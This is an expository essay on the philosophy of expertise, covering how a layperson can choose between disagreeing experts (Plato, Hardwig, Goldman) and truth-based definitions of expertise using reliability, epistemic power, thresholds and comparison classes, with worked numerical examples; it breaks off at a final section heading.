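# Expertise as superior epistemic power, and how a layperson can check an expert's track record

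## The problem of trusting someone whose work you cannot check

People take most of what they believe about medicine, physics or the economy from experts, whose claims they can rarely check. This problem belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from and with one another. An expert is, roughly, someone who can answer more questions in a subject, or domain, correctly than most people can. A layperson, called a "novice" in much of the literature, lacks the knowledge or skill to judge questions in that domain directly. Philosophers have asked since Plato how a layperson can identify experts without first becoming one. Much of the recent discussion goes back to the American philosopher Alvin Goldman, who thought that a person's track record, meaning their past answers and whether each proved true, might be the best evidence a layperson can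 get.

A cardiologist tells a patient with an irregular heartbeat that her condition is dangerous and recommends a procedure. She gets a second opinion from another cardiologist, who says the condition is harmless and should be left alone. Both are properly certified. She has not read the trials they cite and would not understand much of them if she did. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem, and he stipulates that time, cost or ability will keep the layperson from training in the field before she has to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2001) introduces the problem similarly, with a wise layperson who seeks a second opinion and must decide what to do when it contradicts the first.

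A general policy of believing what people say will not help the patient choose between the two cardiologists. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a bare assertion gives a hearer some reason to accept it, even if she knows nothing about the speaker. They may be right, but then the patient has some reason to believe each cardiologist, even though they contradict each other.

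### Plato's doctor

Plato raised this problem in *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), where Socrates and Critias discuss whether temperance could be a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates doubts that such knowledge would be much use. We know health through medicine and building through the builder's art. Someone with only the general knowledge of knowledge could perhaps tell that another man knew something, but not what he knew, and so could not tell a real doctor from an impostor. To test the doctor, he would have to look at cases of health and disease and judge whether the doctor's words were true and his acts right. Socrates asks, "Could anyone follow up either of these points without the medical art?" Critias agrees that nobody could, so only a doctor can expose a false doctor, just as craftsmen recognise others of their own craft.

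According to Socrates, if people could tell who knew what, they could hand each task to someone who understood it, and households and cities would run without error.

The argument has a gap because Socrates assumes that only medical knowledge can show whether a doctor's words are true. This is plausible for a diagnosis on the day the doctor gives it, but much less so for a prediction such as "you will be walking again within a month", which the patient can check by waiting. But our patient has to choose between her cardiologists now, so Plato's puzzle remains largely unsolved for her.

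### Is the layperson's trust blind?

The modern discussion starts with the philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which opens with a list of things he believes without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these, but not for all of them. Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If a layperson, B, has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe some proposition *p*, then B has good reasons to believe *p* too, even though B lacks the evidence for it.

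Hardwig admits that these reasons are odd. They are not evidence for *p*, since the case for *p* gets no stronger when B learns that A has made it, and any chain of such appeals must end with somebody who has the evidence. B may be unable to carry out A's inquiry, assess it, or even understand it. Hardwig says that he cannot read the books that support his own belief in relativity. He still counts B as rational, because otherwise people's beliefs would become less rational as their culture learned more, which would be absurd.

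B can still judge some things, but will have trouble establishing that A really is an expert. Hardwig thinks a layperson may catch the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions. But a patient who suspects that his doctor is incompetent would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm it, which is also Socrates' point. He can ask other physicians, but then he depends on them as well. If the experts disagree and he cannot rank them, Hardwig advises him to suspend belief or, if that is impossible, to settle on a belief in some admittedly nonrational way.

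In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig put the point more strongly. He first calls trust "at least partially blind" and then, as Goldman notes, drops the qualifier. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, observes that if B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons, then justified beliefs connect the two, and it is not obvious that trust is involved. Trust starts to matter when B lacks adequate evidence that A did the work competently and reported it honestly. Kappel thinks Hardwig had this case in mind. Hardwig's main example fits that reading. It is a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. They also cannot simply rely on fear of punishment to keep everyone honest because, as Hardwig argued in 1991, science often punishes fraud weakly or not at all.

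"Blind" trust can mean that the layperson cannot see the expert's reasons, or that she has no good reasons to think the expert reliable. Laypeople normally cannot see the expert's reasons, and Hardwig himself holds that this does not make their beliefs irrational. Having no grounds for trust would be far more serious, but Goldman denies that laypeople must be in that position.

He replies that a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons, R, can still have reasons of her own, R\*, for thinking that the expert's reasons are good, or that one expert's are better than another's. For example, if a stranger states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, it matters a great deal whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old, and a hearer can find that out without doing any mathematics. Someone sitting in a parked car with her eyes closed may accept a bystander's description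 of the passing traffic until she opens her eyes and sees that the bystander is wearing a blindfold. A juror who did not see the crime can still learn whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is.

This is a weaker refutation of Hardwig than it may look, because his formula already gives B reasons about A's reasons and so allows for R\*. Hardwig and Goldman disagree about how often a layperson can get such reasons when experts conflict, and how strong those reasons are. Goldman claims only that it is possible to have them, and says it may not be easy.

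Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* summarises an argument that Miller made in 2015 in support of Hardwig. Scientists sometimes announce discoveries on defective evidence, and a colleague who hears such an announcement cannot tell it from one based on sound evidence. He gains knowledge only when the evidence is sound, although his own evidence about the speaker is the same in both cases. Part of what justifies his belief must therefore be in someone else's mind. This seems a good argument about what knowledge requires. It has less bearing on the patient deciding which cardiologist to believe, because she cannot directly consult the evidence in either cardiologist's mind and can use only the reasons available to her.

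### Being an expert, spotting one, deferring to one

What an expert is, how to recognise one, and how far to defer to one are separate questions. On deference, Hardwig holds that a layperson may raise objections, but only people with the expert's training can judge whether an objection is any good. If they dismiss it, she should accept that, even though it still seems good to her, unless she has grounds to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig also thinks that a patient with conflicting medical opinions should not read up on the condition and then diagnose himself. A patient could accept all of this and still not know which cardiologist to defer to. A patient who had identified the better cardiologist might also reasonably put only somewhat more confidence in her than in the other, and Goldman's way of posing the problem allows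 for that.

The definition of an expert also needs to be separate from the question of how to recognize one. Hardwig declines to define experts by the truth of their views, partly because it would then often be impossible to say who is an expert. Goldman does tie expertise to truth, and he treats identifying experts as a separate problem. Goldman's approach seems better, since someone can surely be an expert even if nobody around them can tell.

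Goldman distinguishes experts from reputational experts, whom people widely believe to be experts, whether or not they are right. People rely on reputation because it is much easier to observe than expertise. Gloria Origgi, whose work Miller and Freiman review, points out that anyone who uses the usual signs of reputation faces uncertainty about how closely a sign correlates with reliability and how much other people value it. In science, the signs can become worse indicators, for example when administrators prefer a measure such as a journal's impact factor because it is a number.

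Goldman also limits his subject to experts in judgement, people who have an unusual amount of knowledge in a domain and can use it to answer new questions. He sets aside violinists and billiards players, whose expertise lies in performance. He concedes that the distinction is not sharp. A cardiologist who has to thread a catheter as well as recommend the procedure needs both kinds of expertise, and a patient might have reason to trust her skill with the catheter more than her advice.

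### Why scientists can check each other

Scientists seem to manage this problem well enough among themselves, and in 1993 the philosopher Philip Kitcher described how. A scientist can judge a colleague directly, by comparing the colleague's claims with her own opinions on the same subject, or indirectly, by asking other scientists whom she has already judged that way. Kitcher calls this "calibration", but forecasters use that word for something quite different, so "judging others by one's own opinions" is a safer name. Both methods depend on the scientist having views of her own that she has some right to rely on. Socrates' craftsmen, who can recognise their own kind, are in the same position. The layperson has no views in the domain, or none that she trusts enough to judge a specialist by.

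Hardwig stresses that scientists, too, are constantly in the layperson's position within their own fields, because they lack both the time and the range of skills to check what they build on. Susann Wagenknecht's field research on an interdisciplinary team, which Miller and Freiman describe, supports this. The scientists asked their collaborators clarifying questions, watched how they handled them, and considered whether they worked at prestigious institutions or published in high-ranking journals, much of which an outsider could also do.

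### What a layperson has to go on

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between two experts. He does not claim the list is complete.

- She can listen to the two of them argue, and even if she cannot judge their premises she may notice that one has an answer to every point and the other has none.
- She can find out which of them other experts agree with, though numbers add little if those others have merely copied their opinions.
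- She can turn to meta-experts, people able to judge who is an expert in the domain, whose verdicts also reach her in the form of degrees and professional licences.
- She can look for interests and biases that might distort what either expert tells her.
- She can look at their track records.

Interests are often the easiest of these to discover, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Companies may choose to sponsor the more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove that money biased anyone's judgement. But a layperson who knew only who had paid for each study would still have good reason to be more careful with the company-sponsored ones.

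Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, object that Goldman and his successors assume laypeople are competent and unbiased. Drawing on Hugo Mercier's review of the psychological evidence, they find that people do assess messages roughly as Goldman recommends, giving weight to a speaker's past performance, majority opinion and the speaker's incentives. But people also depart from this in systematic ways, and some groups end up following anti-science gurus. This is a fair objection to Goldman's picture of the layperson, but it doesn't affect the value of the evidence he recommends. Elizabeth Anderson, whose 2011 work the paper discusses, argued that people with internet access and basic research skills could make reliable judgements about whom to believe on climate change.

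Goldman says that track records "may provide the novice's best source of evidence", and the weaknesses of the other four sources partly explain why. Coached witnesses and skilled debaters can look better informed than they are. Ratings and credentials come from other experts, whose own standing someone would have to establish, and a bias shared by a whole field will affect both its experts' agreement and their appraisals of each other. A track record bears directly on whether this person's answers tend to be true, which is what the patient wants to know. It can also support the other sources, because laypeople who have verified a few experts for themselves have some reason to listen when those experts vouch for others.

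Goldman himself raises the obvious objection that a layperson must know the right answers to score someone's past answers, but by definition she has no usable opinions in the domain. This looks like Socrates' problem again. Goldman replies that anybody may later be able to answer a question that only an expert can answer today, once the event has happened or the treatment has worked. He does not think this helps everyone. A juror who hears two rival expert witnesses has no opportunity to collect their records, and a patient with a week to decide may be no better off unless somebody has already kept her cardiologists' records.

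## Expertise as greater power to answer questions truly

A track record can show that a cardiologist is an expert only if expertise has something to do with giving true answers. Goldman thought it did, and between 1991 and 2016 he published several versions of a definition based on this idea. Other philosophers have found counterexamples to most of them. These show what someone would have to count to say that one doctor knows more than another.

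### Reliability and power

A person's reliability is the share of her answers that are true. Her epistemic power is her capacity to reach many true answers. A simple measure of this power is the share of all the questions she is asked, including those she leaves unanswered, that she answers correctly.

Reliability is a more familiar notion than power. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes a reliable process as one that produces a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* calls reliability "global" when it concerns all or many uses of a method, and a score over a long list of questions is global in this sense. The idea of power also comes from Goldman's work, especially *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986). Thomas Grundmann's *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* explains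 power as the ability to produce a large number of true beliefs.

Suppose that three people get the same 100 questions about heart disease and may leave blank any they would rather not answer.

| | Answers given | True | False | Reliability | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious person | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Specialist | 90 | 81 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Layperson | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

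Power equals reliability multiplied by the share of the questions the person answers, so the specialist's power is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, and the cautious person's is 1.00 × 0.10 = 0.10.

If only reliability mattered, the cautious person would be the greatest expert of the three, although she does not answer 90 of the questions. She could have got the same perfect score by answering one easy question and skipping the rest. Grundmann treats it as a platitude that such people are not experts. They may be sceptics who suspend judgement on nearly everything, or people who do not care about the subject.

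Counting true beliefs has the opposite problem. A gullible reader who believes whatever he reads about the heart might have an answer to all 100 questions, 45 of them true. He would have 20 more true beliefs than the layperson, but his reliability would be only 0.45, while hers is 0.50. Grundmann uses this kind of case against the simplest truth-based definition, on which an expert is anyone with more true beliefs than the majority. People who think critically will reject some truths along with the falsehoods, so an uncritical reader can easily end up with more true beliefs than they have, and it would be strange if they then had to defer to him.

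Power alone does not solve this problem, since the gullible reader's power is 0.45 and the layperson's is 0.25. If all the questions were yes-or-no, someone who knew nothing could expect a power of about 0.50 by tossing a coin for each.

Grundmann therefore combines the two notions in what he calls objectual competence, the ability to form many beliefs about a domain reliably. This seems right, but it leaves open how to weigh reliability against power. Suppose a second specialist answers only 60 of the questions and gets 59 right, for a reliability of 0.98 and a power of 0.59. Whether she or her colleague is the greater expert depends on how bad a false answer is. If a true answer earns one point and a false one loses *c* points, her colleague scores 81 − 9*c* and she scores 59 − *c*, so she scores higher if *c* is greater than 2.75. A patient considering an irreversible operation might well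 think a false answer was that bad, but a student revising for an exam probably wouldn't.

It also seems a mistake to require that an expert beat other people on both reliability and power. The specialist in the table would then not be superior to the cautious person, who never errs. It would be more sensible to require that an expert be highly reliable, and then compare people by their power.

### From "core questions" to a repaired definition

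Goldman's 1991 definition appeared in a paper on epistemic paternalism, the practice of interfering with people's inquiries for their own good, as when a judge keeps a defendant's criminal record from the jury. Goldman held that anyone who does this should be an expert. In the summary given by Croce (2018) in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, an expert has either true answers to the core questions in a domain or the capacity to acquire them. This version does not compare the expert with anyone else.

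The idea that experts must be superior to laypeople came later, and Grundmann traces it to Goldman's *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999). He finds Goldman admitting there that an expert might need something like power as well as reliability, though Goldman never worked this into a definition. In the same book, Goldman distinguishes a strong sense of "knowledge" from a weak sense in which it just means true belief. He often uses the weak sense when he says that experts have more knowledge, meaning only that they have more true beliefs.

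In 2001 Goldman proposed that experts have more true beliefs "and/or" fewer false ones in their domain than the vast majority of people do. He added that they must have a substantial body of truths and be able to use it to answer new questions. An expert knows which part of her information to use, how to use it, and when to consult an external apparatus or data bank. A list of questions may not test this capacity, because a man who had memorised the answers to the 100 heart questions would have a power of 1.00 on that list and might do no better than the layperson on the next 100.

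*Expertise* (Goldman, 2016) gives the truth-linked (TL) definitions of an expert that philosophers now usually discuss. According to TL1, a person is an expert about a domain if and only if she has more true beliefs and fewer false beliefs about it than most people. TL2 adds that the absolute number of her true beliefs about the domain must be "very substantial". Goldman allows high confidence in truths to count in place of outright beliefs.

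Grundmann's repaired version, VA4, replaces the count of beliefs with objectual competence. Someone is an expert about a domain at a given time if and only if, at that time, she is more competent in it than the majority and also sufficiently competent. This definition restores the capacity to answer questions, which TL1 and TL2 leave out, and requires both reliability and power. Grundmann considers it the best available truth-based definition of experts, though he prefers an evidence-based one.

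### Why experts may have more false beliefs than most people

TL1 requires experts to have fewer false beliefs than most people. This is a bad requirement because people who have never thought about a subject have no false beliefs about it. The specialist in the table has nine false beliefs about heart disease. If 600 people in a town of 1,000 have never thought about any of the 100 questions, she has more false beliefs about heart disease than most people in the town, so she is not an expert according to TL1.

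Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, builds on earlier objections by Oliver Scholz and David Coady to argue that having fewer false beliefs is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise. It is not necessary because experts care about their subject, form many beliefs about it and propose new theories, so they run a greater risk of error than people who ignore it. To show that it is not sufficient, he describes a herbalist who suspends judgement on everything to do with conventional medical experiments. She has no false beliefs about an experimental cancer drug, while the oncologists testing it probably have several. Yet anyone who wanted to know about the drug's side effects would ask the oncologists. Under the 2001 wording, with its "and/or", the herbalist would qualify as an expert.

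Croce proposes dropping the requirement that experts have fewer false beliefs and asking only that they have more true ones. The specialist then counts as an expert, but so does the gullible reader. Goldman has a better repair in a footnote. He concedes that one false belief about a newly found planet should not disqualify the astronomer who found it, even though her colleagues, who have never heard of the planet, have no false beliefs about it. He suggests that experts may only need a comparatively high ratio of true to false beliefs. The specialist, with nine true beliefs for every false one, then correctly ranks above the layperson, who has one for one. But the cautious person still has the best ratio, so the definition must also require a large number of true beliefs. This is in effect Grundmann's combination of reliability and power.

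### Important questions and trivial ones

So far every question has counted equally, so someone could qualify as an expert on heart drugs by knowing when each got its name and who first sold it, without knowing which ones prevent strokes. In 1991 Goldman had avoided this difficulty by considering only "core" questions. In a note to TL1 he grants that the truths an expert knows should be comparatively important for understanding the domain, but says he sees no easy way to spell this out.

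Weights can change which of two doctors ranks higher. Suppose that 10 of the 100 heart questions are core questions worth five points each and the other 90 are worth one point each, for a total of 140. One doctor answers 80 minor questions and one core question truly. Another answers 50 minor questions and nine core questions truly. Their unweighted powers are 0.81 and 0.59. With the weights, the first doctor gets 85 points out of 140, or 0.61, and the second gets 95, or 0.68. A patient may reasonably choose different weights from a professor of cardiology, since the patient cares mostly about questions that bear on her own treatment.

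Goldman (2001) also distinguishes a domain's primary questions, which its researchers chiefly want to answer, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what prominent researchers make of it. An expert in his strong sense knows an unusual amount about both. He concedes that someone who has mastered the literature but is largely wrong on the primary questions may still be an expert in a weak sense. Such a person would score high on a test made up mostly of secondary questions, which would mislead a patient who wanted to know whether a treatment works.

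Goldman admits that beliefs are hard to count. Does someone who believes that a drug thins the blood have a separate belief that it thins the blood of left-handed people? A fixed list of questions avoids this difficulty, but the result depends on who wrote the list.

### Does an expert have to be good, or only better?

Being better than most people can be very easy. Eder and Brössel point out in their encyclopedia entry *Experts* that if this were enough for expertise, 49% of the population would plausibly be experts in many domains. An ordinary educated adult would also become an expert in a population with enough children. Goldman (2001) gives the example of Jones, who lives among people with mostly false beliefs about some domain and differs from them only in avoiding a few of their errors. Goldman says that Jones is not an expert, and concludes that experts must meet a threshold condition,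 which requires them to be good in absolute terms.

Goldman's later example is an astronomer who has just discovered a planet in a distant galaxy. She has three beliefs about it, all true, and almost nobody else knows that it exists. He doubts that she is an expert on the planet, because a few true beliefs aren't enough. Measuring expertise by power leads to the same conclusion if there are many questions to ask. If 100 questions about the planet are worth asking and she can answer three, her power is 0.03. If the domain included only those three questions, her power would be 1.00.

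Grundmann argues for a threshold because he thinks laypeople should defer to experts. A person who is slightly better than a very incompetent majority may still be wrong more often than right. Telling laypeople to defer to her would then be bad advice, and on yes-or-no questions they would do better to believe the opposite of what she said.

One might try to avoid a threshold by making the comparison stricter. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, observes that anyone who has taken a college chemistry class probably knows more chemistry than most people do, and considers requiring an expert to be at the 99.99th percentile or higher. She notes that even this may not be enough if the comparison is only with contemporaries. Democritus may have had more true beliefs about matter than anyone else alive at the time, but it does not follow that he was an expert on its composition. A percentile also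 produces the same proportion of experts in every domain, so one person in 10,000 would be an expert in astrology, just as in anatomy, however little the best astrologers could predict.

David Coady disagrees. According to Alexandra's (2014) review of his book *What to Believe Now*, he defines an expert as someone with a "significantly greater store of accurate information" about a subject than most people have. He counts such people as experts "whether or not they are well-informed from a God's-eye point of view" (quoted in Croce). He thinks of experts as people laypeople can go to for accurate answers, and for that purpose it seems enough that an expert knows a good deal more than those who consult her.

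Croce supports this with the case of Emma, a young member of a closed community whose leader claims to cure people with spiritual powers. Emma has read an introductory medical textbook and now challenges him. She falls below any reasonable threshold for medical expertise, but she can teach her neighbours a good deal of medicine. Croce says that if experts exist to help laypeople, then Emma is an expert in her community and Goldman's threshold is a mistake. He does not accept that premise, because he thinks the ability to advance a field is what makes someone an expert.

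Coady can answer some of the counterexamples because he requires an expert to have significantly more accurate information, and both Jones and Grundmann's expert among incompetents are only slightly better than their neighbours. But someone who is right 40% of the time among people who are right 5% of the time would be far better informed than they are and still usually wrong.

Suppose Emma answers 50 out of 100 medical questions and gets 30 right, while the healer answers all 100 and gets 10 right. Her neighbours should clearly prefer her opinion to his, but it is less certain that they should act on it, because two in five of her answers are false. Coady seems right about whom they should prefer, and Goldman and Grundmann seem right that this does not settle whether to believe her. People usually call someone an expert to say that others can rely on what she tells them, and the threshold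 is worth keeping for that use of the word. Nobody has said where it should lie. Goldman calls it vague, and Eder and Brössel ask how much of all possible knowledge of physics a person must have before she has enough.

There is also a case for keeping the threshold and dropping the comparison with other people. Goldman, crediting Holly Smith, suggests that the vast majority of native English speakers may be experts about English even if they are not much better at it than most other native speakers. Eder and Brössel add that there could be domains in which everyone knows everything there is to know. They also report an argument by the philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson, who imagines that all the laypeople in a domain die. Most of the surviving experts would no longer be better than most people, but Watson finds it hard to believe that they would stop being experts. Grundmann, however, thinks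 the meaning of the word "expert" rules out everyone being an expert at the same task.

These cases threaten the comparison less than they seem to, because who counts as an expert depends on who the others are. Most people in the world are not native speakers of English, and a native speaker does know an exceptional amount about it compared with them. The survivors of Watson's catastrophe are still much better than the people who died. Goldman himself thinks that "expert" is a fluid word that speakers apply by different criteria in different contexts.

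### Better than whom?

Suppose Fileva's chemistry student can truly answer 40 out of 100 chemistry questions, and that she and the people she is compared with are about equally reliable when they do answer.

| Comparison class | Typical power | The student, at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Her household | 0.10 | Far superior |
| The general public | 0.15 | Superior |
| Others who took the same class | 0.40 | Equal |
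| Professional chemists | 0.85 | Far inferior |

The student's knowledge is the same in all four rows. Fileva is willing to call a well-read layperson the household "expert" because that person can overrule relatives who know less. With a threshold of, say, 0.70, the student would not count as an expert in the full sense in any row.

Philosophers usually call epistemic superiority over one particular person "epistemic authority." In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) says that one person is in fact an authority for another if she is in a substantially better position to reach the truth, or some other epistemic good, in a given domain at a given time. If one of them is right 80% of the time and the other 78%, Jäger says, we would not normally call the better one an authority for the other.

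A person can be an authority in this sense without being an expert. Most parents are authorities on elementary algebra for their young children, although they don't have more true beliefs about it than most people. Jäger borrows from Croce the example of a grandmother who can explain to her grandchild how fish breathe without knowing much about fish. Neither the parents nor the grandmother have to pass a general threshold to count as authorities. Conversely, a leading cardiologist is an expert relative to the public but not an authority for a colleague who is just as good.

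Any competent cardiologist is an authority for a patient who has never studied medicine, and this may be a good reason for her to prefer the cardiologist's judgement to her own. But it does not help her when two cardiologists disagree, because both know far more about medicine than she does, and she needs to know how they compare with each other.

In *The Abuse of Expertise and the Problem with Public Economics*, Barnes explicitly defines a related concept, the "recognized expert", relative to a particular group. A recognized expert can help the group's members with problems in a domain that they couldn't solve alone, and both she and they correctly believe this. A mechanic might be a recognized expert for his customers but not for the other mechanics in town.

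### Experts of their time

Goldman also asks whether we should compare an expert with everyone in history or only with people alive at the same time. He answers that there is no clear-cut rule and that speakers choose a comparison class as they go along. The best physician of the eighth century had many false medical beliefs, more than an average physician has today, but he was plausibly a medical expert for his period. Suppose he could correctly answer 30 out of 100 medical questions when his contemporaries could answer 10, and that an ordinary member of the public can now answer 40. With the same beliefs, he would be an expert relative to the eighth century and below average relative to us.

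Grundmann says the same about the astronomer Ptolemy, who was an expert in his day but did not know that the earth goes round the sun, as every high school student now does. He contrasts Ptolemy with the phrenologist Franz Gall, who judged people's personalities by the shape of their skulls. Gall was never an expert, because the shape of a skull is no basis for judging personality. According to Grundmann, Ptolemy counts as an expert because he is compared with his contemporaries, while Gall does not because he falls below the threshold.

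This is neat, but Ptolemy himself may not pass the threshold. Watson presses this point in The Brains Blog's *Expertise and Cognition*, noting that we think of Copernicus and Newton as experts, although physicists now regard a substantial portion of their beliefs as false. The truths of physics have not changed since then, so if Copernicus would miss a fixed threshold today, he also missed it in his own day. According to Eder and Brössel, Watson suggests letting the threshold vary with time as well.

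If the threshold for a period is set at whatever the best people of that period could reach, it may be low enough to count Gall as an expert for being the best phrenologist of his generation. The threshold would then add nothing to the comparison.

A more promising approach may be to ask which questions these people could answer. Ptolemy was wrong that the planets orbit the earth, but his system let him answer truly many questions about roughly where a planet would appear on a given night. Gall could not have used skulls to answer any similar set of questions about personality better than by guessing. A fixed threshold could therefore admit Ptolemy and exclude Gall, as long as it is fairly modest and the domain consists of questions such as where Mars will be next month. Whether the eighth-century physician would qualify is harder to say, because it depends on how many of his patients' questions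 he could answer better than by guessing. He may well have done much better on broken bones than on fevers.

A person can also gain or lose expertise over a career. Jäger repeats an example from Linda Zagzebski in which a doctor who used to give sane and safe advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should stop treating her as a medical authority, however good she was before.

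### How wide is a domain?

A person's epistemic power is the share of a set of questions that they can answer truly, so it depends on the set. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, treats a field as just a set of questions or topics, which can be extremely narrow. A field need not match a university department, and the boundary between two fields may be blurred, as it is between biochemistry and molecular biology.

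Coady also thinks that some domains, such as morality and science as a whole, are too "vast and amorphous" for anyone to be significantly better informed about them than most people are, so they cannot have experts. Alexandra replies that history, geography and law are vast and amorphous too, and we do not deny that they have experts. He also thinks that Coady's own definition implies that there are moral experts if there are moral truths. A morally sensitive historian who has read about many cultures will know more facts about human behaviour than most people, and so be able to make more true moral judgements about it. Alexandra takes this as a sign that the definition needs changing rather than as proof that moral experts exist. His reply about history seems correct, since a historian who knows a lot about one century and little about the others may still know far more history than most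 people.

A wide domain can hide differences that matter a lot to someone with a particular problem. Suppose the two cardiologists each face 100 questions, 20 about irregular heartbeats and 80 about other heart conditions. Dr A truly answers 14 of the 20 and 76 of the 80, while Dr B truly answers 19 of the 20 and 64 of the 80. Dr A has the greater power in cardiology as a whole, at 0.90 against 0.83. But Dr B has the greater power on irregular heartbeats, at 0.95 against 0.70, so a patient with an irregular heartbeat should prefer Dr B. Narrower domains are therefore more informative, though they contain fewer past answers to check.

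A field of expertise cannot be narrowed to a single question. A person's power on one question can only be 1 or 0, so if that were enough for expertise, anyone who guessed right would be an expert on that question. Expertise concerns how someone does over many questions. Jäger points out that authority, by contrast, may concern a single proposition, as when someone phones from another part of the world and mentions that the sun is shining there. The caller knows this because of where she is, and needs no expertise in meteorology.

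The better of two experts may still be wrong about the one thing a patient asks. Suppose that one doctor's reliability is 0.90 and another's is 0.80, that their errors are independent, and that they disagree about a yes-or-no question, so exactly one of them is right. The probability that the better doctor is right and the other wrong is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, and the probability of the reverse is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. When they disagree, then, the better doctor is right with probability 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. A patient who always followed the better doctor would do better than one who tossed a coin, but the better doctor would still be wrong in about three disagreements out of ten.

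### Experts outside their field

Since expertise belongs to a domain, a person can take the reputation for it into a domain where she has none. Ballantyne calls this epistemic trespassing. A trespasser has the competence to make good judgements in one field, moves to another where she lacks it, and passes judgement anyway. His main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and later asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Researchers ran studies and found that the doses did not have these effects, and Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. (Neil Levy and a co-author use the word more broadly, so that Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, count anyone without expertise who judges the evidence for herself.)

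In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates says he questioned the craftsmen of Athens and found that they knew many fine things, but that each, because he was good at his craft, also thought himself wise about other important matters.

Pauling's case is easy to recognise because chemistry and clinical medicine are clearly different fields. Ballantyne thinks trespassing is more common and harder to spot with what he calls hybridized questions, which people can answer well only by combining evidence or skills from several fields. One example is what caused the end-Cretaceous extinction, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. An expert in any one of these fields has some of the evidence and skills needed to answer the question, but may not notice that she lacks the rest.

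Fileva, writing in April 2020, gives the example of the COVID-19 lockdowns. Epidemiologists, who are experts on the spread of disease, recommended them. But whether a lockdown is a good idea all things considered also depends on its economic effects, on isolation's effect on the mental health of people who live alone, and on how much weight each consideration should get. Fileva sees no reason to think that epidemiologists are experts at this weighing. Even if we set the weighing aside, partial expertise can leave a conclusion quite insecure. Suppose that the answer depends on three judgements, one each about infection, the economy and mental health, and that an epidemiologist is right 90% of the time about infection but only half the time about each of the other two, like a layperson. If her errors are independent, the chance that she is right on all three is 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.50, or about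 23%.

A single word in a question can take an expert outside her domain. Barnes describes a March 2018 panel that asked American economists whether new tariffs on steel and aluminium would "improve Americans' welfare". The Harvard economist Oliver Hart answered no, explaining that free trade almost always increases national income. That claim belongs to economics, but to reach a conclusion about welfare, as ordinary people understand the word, he must also assume that a higher national income makes Americans better off. Barnes denies that economists have any special knowledge of what makes people's lives go well.

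Ballantyne thinks experts may look into questions in other fields. He objects only when they hold confident opinions there without the competence to back them up. Experts can acquire that competence. When neuroscientists and psychologists announced that free will was an illusion, the philosopher Al Mele learned enough of their science to judge how it bore on the philosophical debate. Ballantyne says that most philosophers and scientists interested in free will have not done the same.

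## Rival definitions, and what a good record leaves unproved

A patient might learn that a cardiologist's answers are nearly always true without knowing how he reaches them, and she may not care. But several philosophers think that how he reaches them determines whether he is an expert. Their best argument uses the example of a man with an unusually helpful friend.

### The man who asks Andrew

Grundmann uses a case he calls FREE RIDER to argue against VA4, his own repaired version of the truth-based definition. Max knows no advanced mathematics and cannot prove anything, but his close friend Andrew is a world-famous mathematician who immediately answers any mathematical question Max asks him.

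1. Someone is competent in a domain if he can reliably form many beliefs about it, whether or not he deserves any credit for getting them right.
2. With Andrew's help, Max can form a great many mathematical beliefs, almost all of them true.
3. So Max is more competent in mathematics than the majority, and competent enough in absolute terms.
4. VA4 therefore makes Max an expert mathematician.
5. But Max is not an expert mathematician, because he cannot do any complex mathematics on his own.

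If this is right, VA4 is false. Grundmann concludes that someone who gets all his beliefs about a domain from other people is never an expert on it, even if those people are experts. Defining experts by knowledge instead of true belief doesn't help, since Max can come to know a lot of mathematics by listening to Andrew.

Max is a harder case for a definition by power than someone who has memorised a list. Croce imagines Denny, a ski instructor with a remarkable memory, who learns the answers to all 10,000 questions that might appear on a 100-question physiology exam. During the exam he sends his brother the answers, with five deliberate mistakes to avoid suspicion, and his brother passes with distinction. Like the man who had memorised the 100 heart questions, Denny could not answer a new list, so a definition by power can exclude him. Max can answer new questions by asking Andrew.

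Goldman mentions another possible counterexample, someone whose true beliefs come from lucky guesses. Suppose a woman who knows no medicine guesses the answers to 20 yes-or-no medical questions, believes her guesses, and is right every time. She now has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about these questions than most people, so she satisfies TL1, which counts beliefs. But she should expect to get only about ten of the next 20 right. Power is a capacity, and hers was about 0.50 all along. The lucky guesser is therefore a problem for definitions that count true beliefs, but not for a definition by power.

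### Is Max an expert after all?

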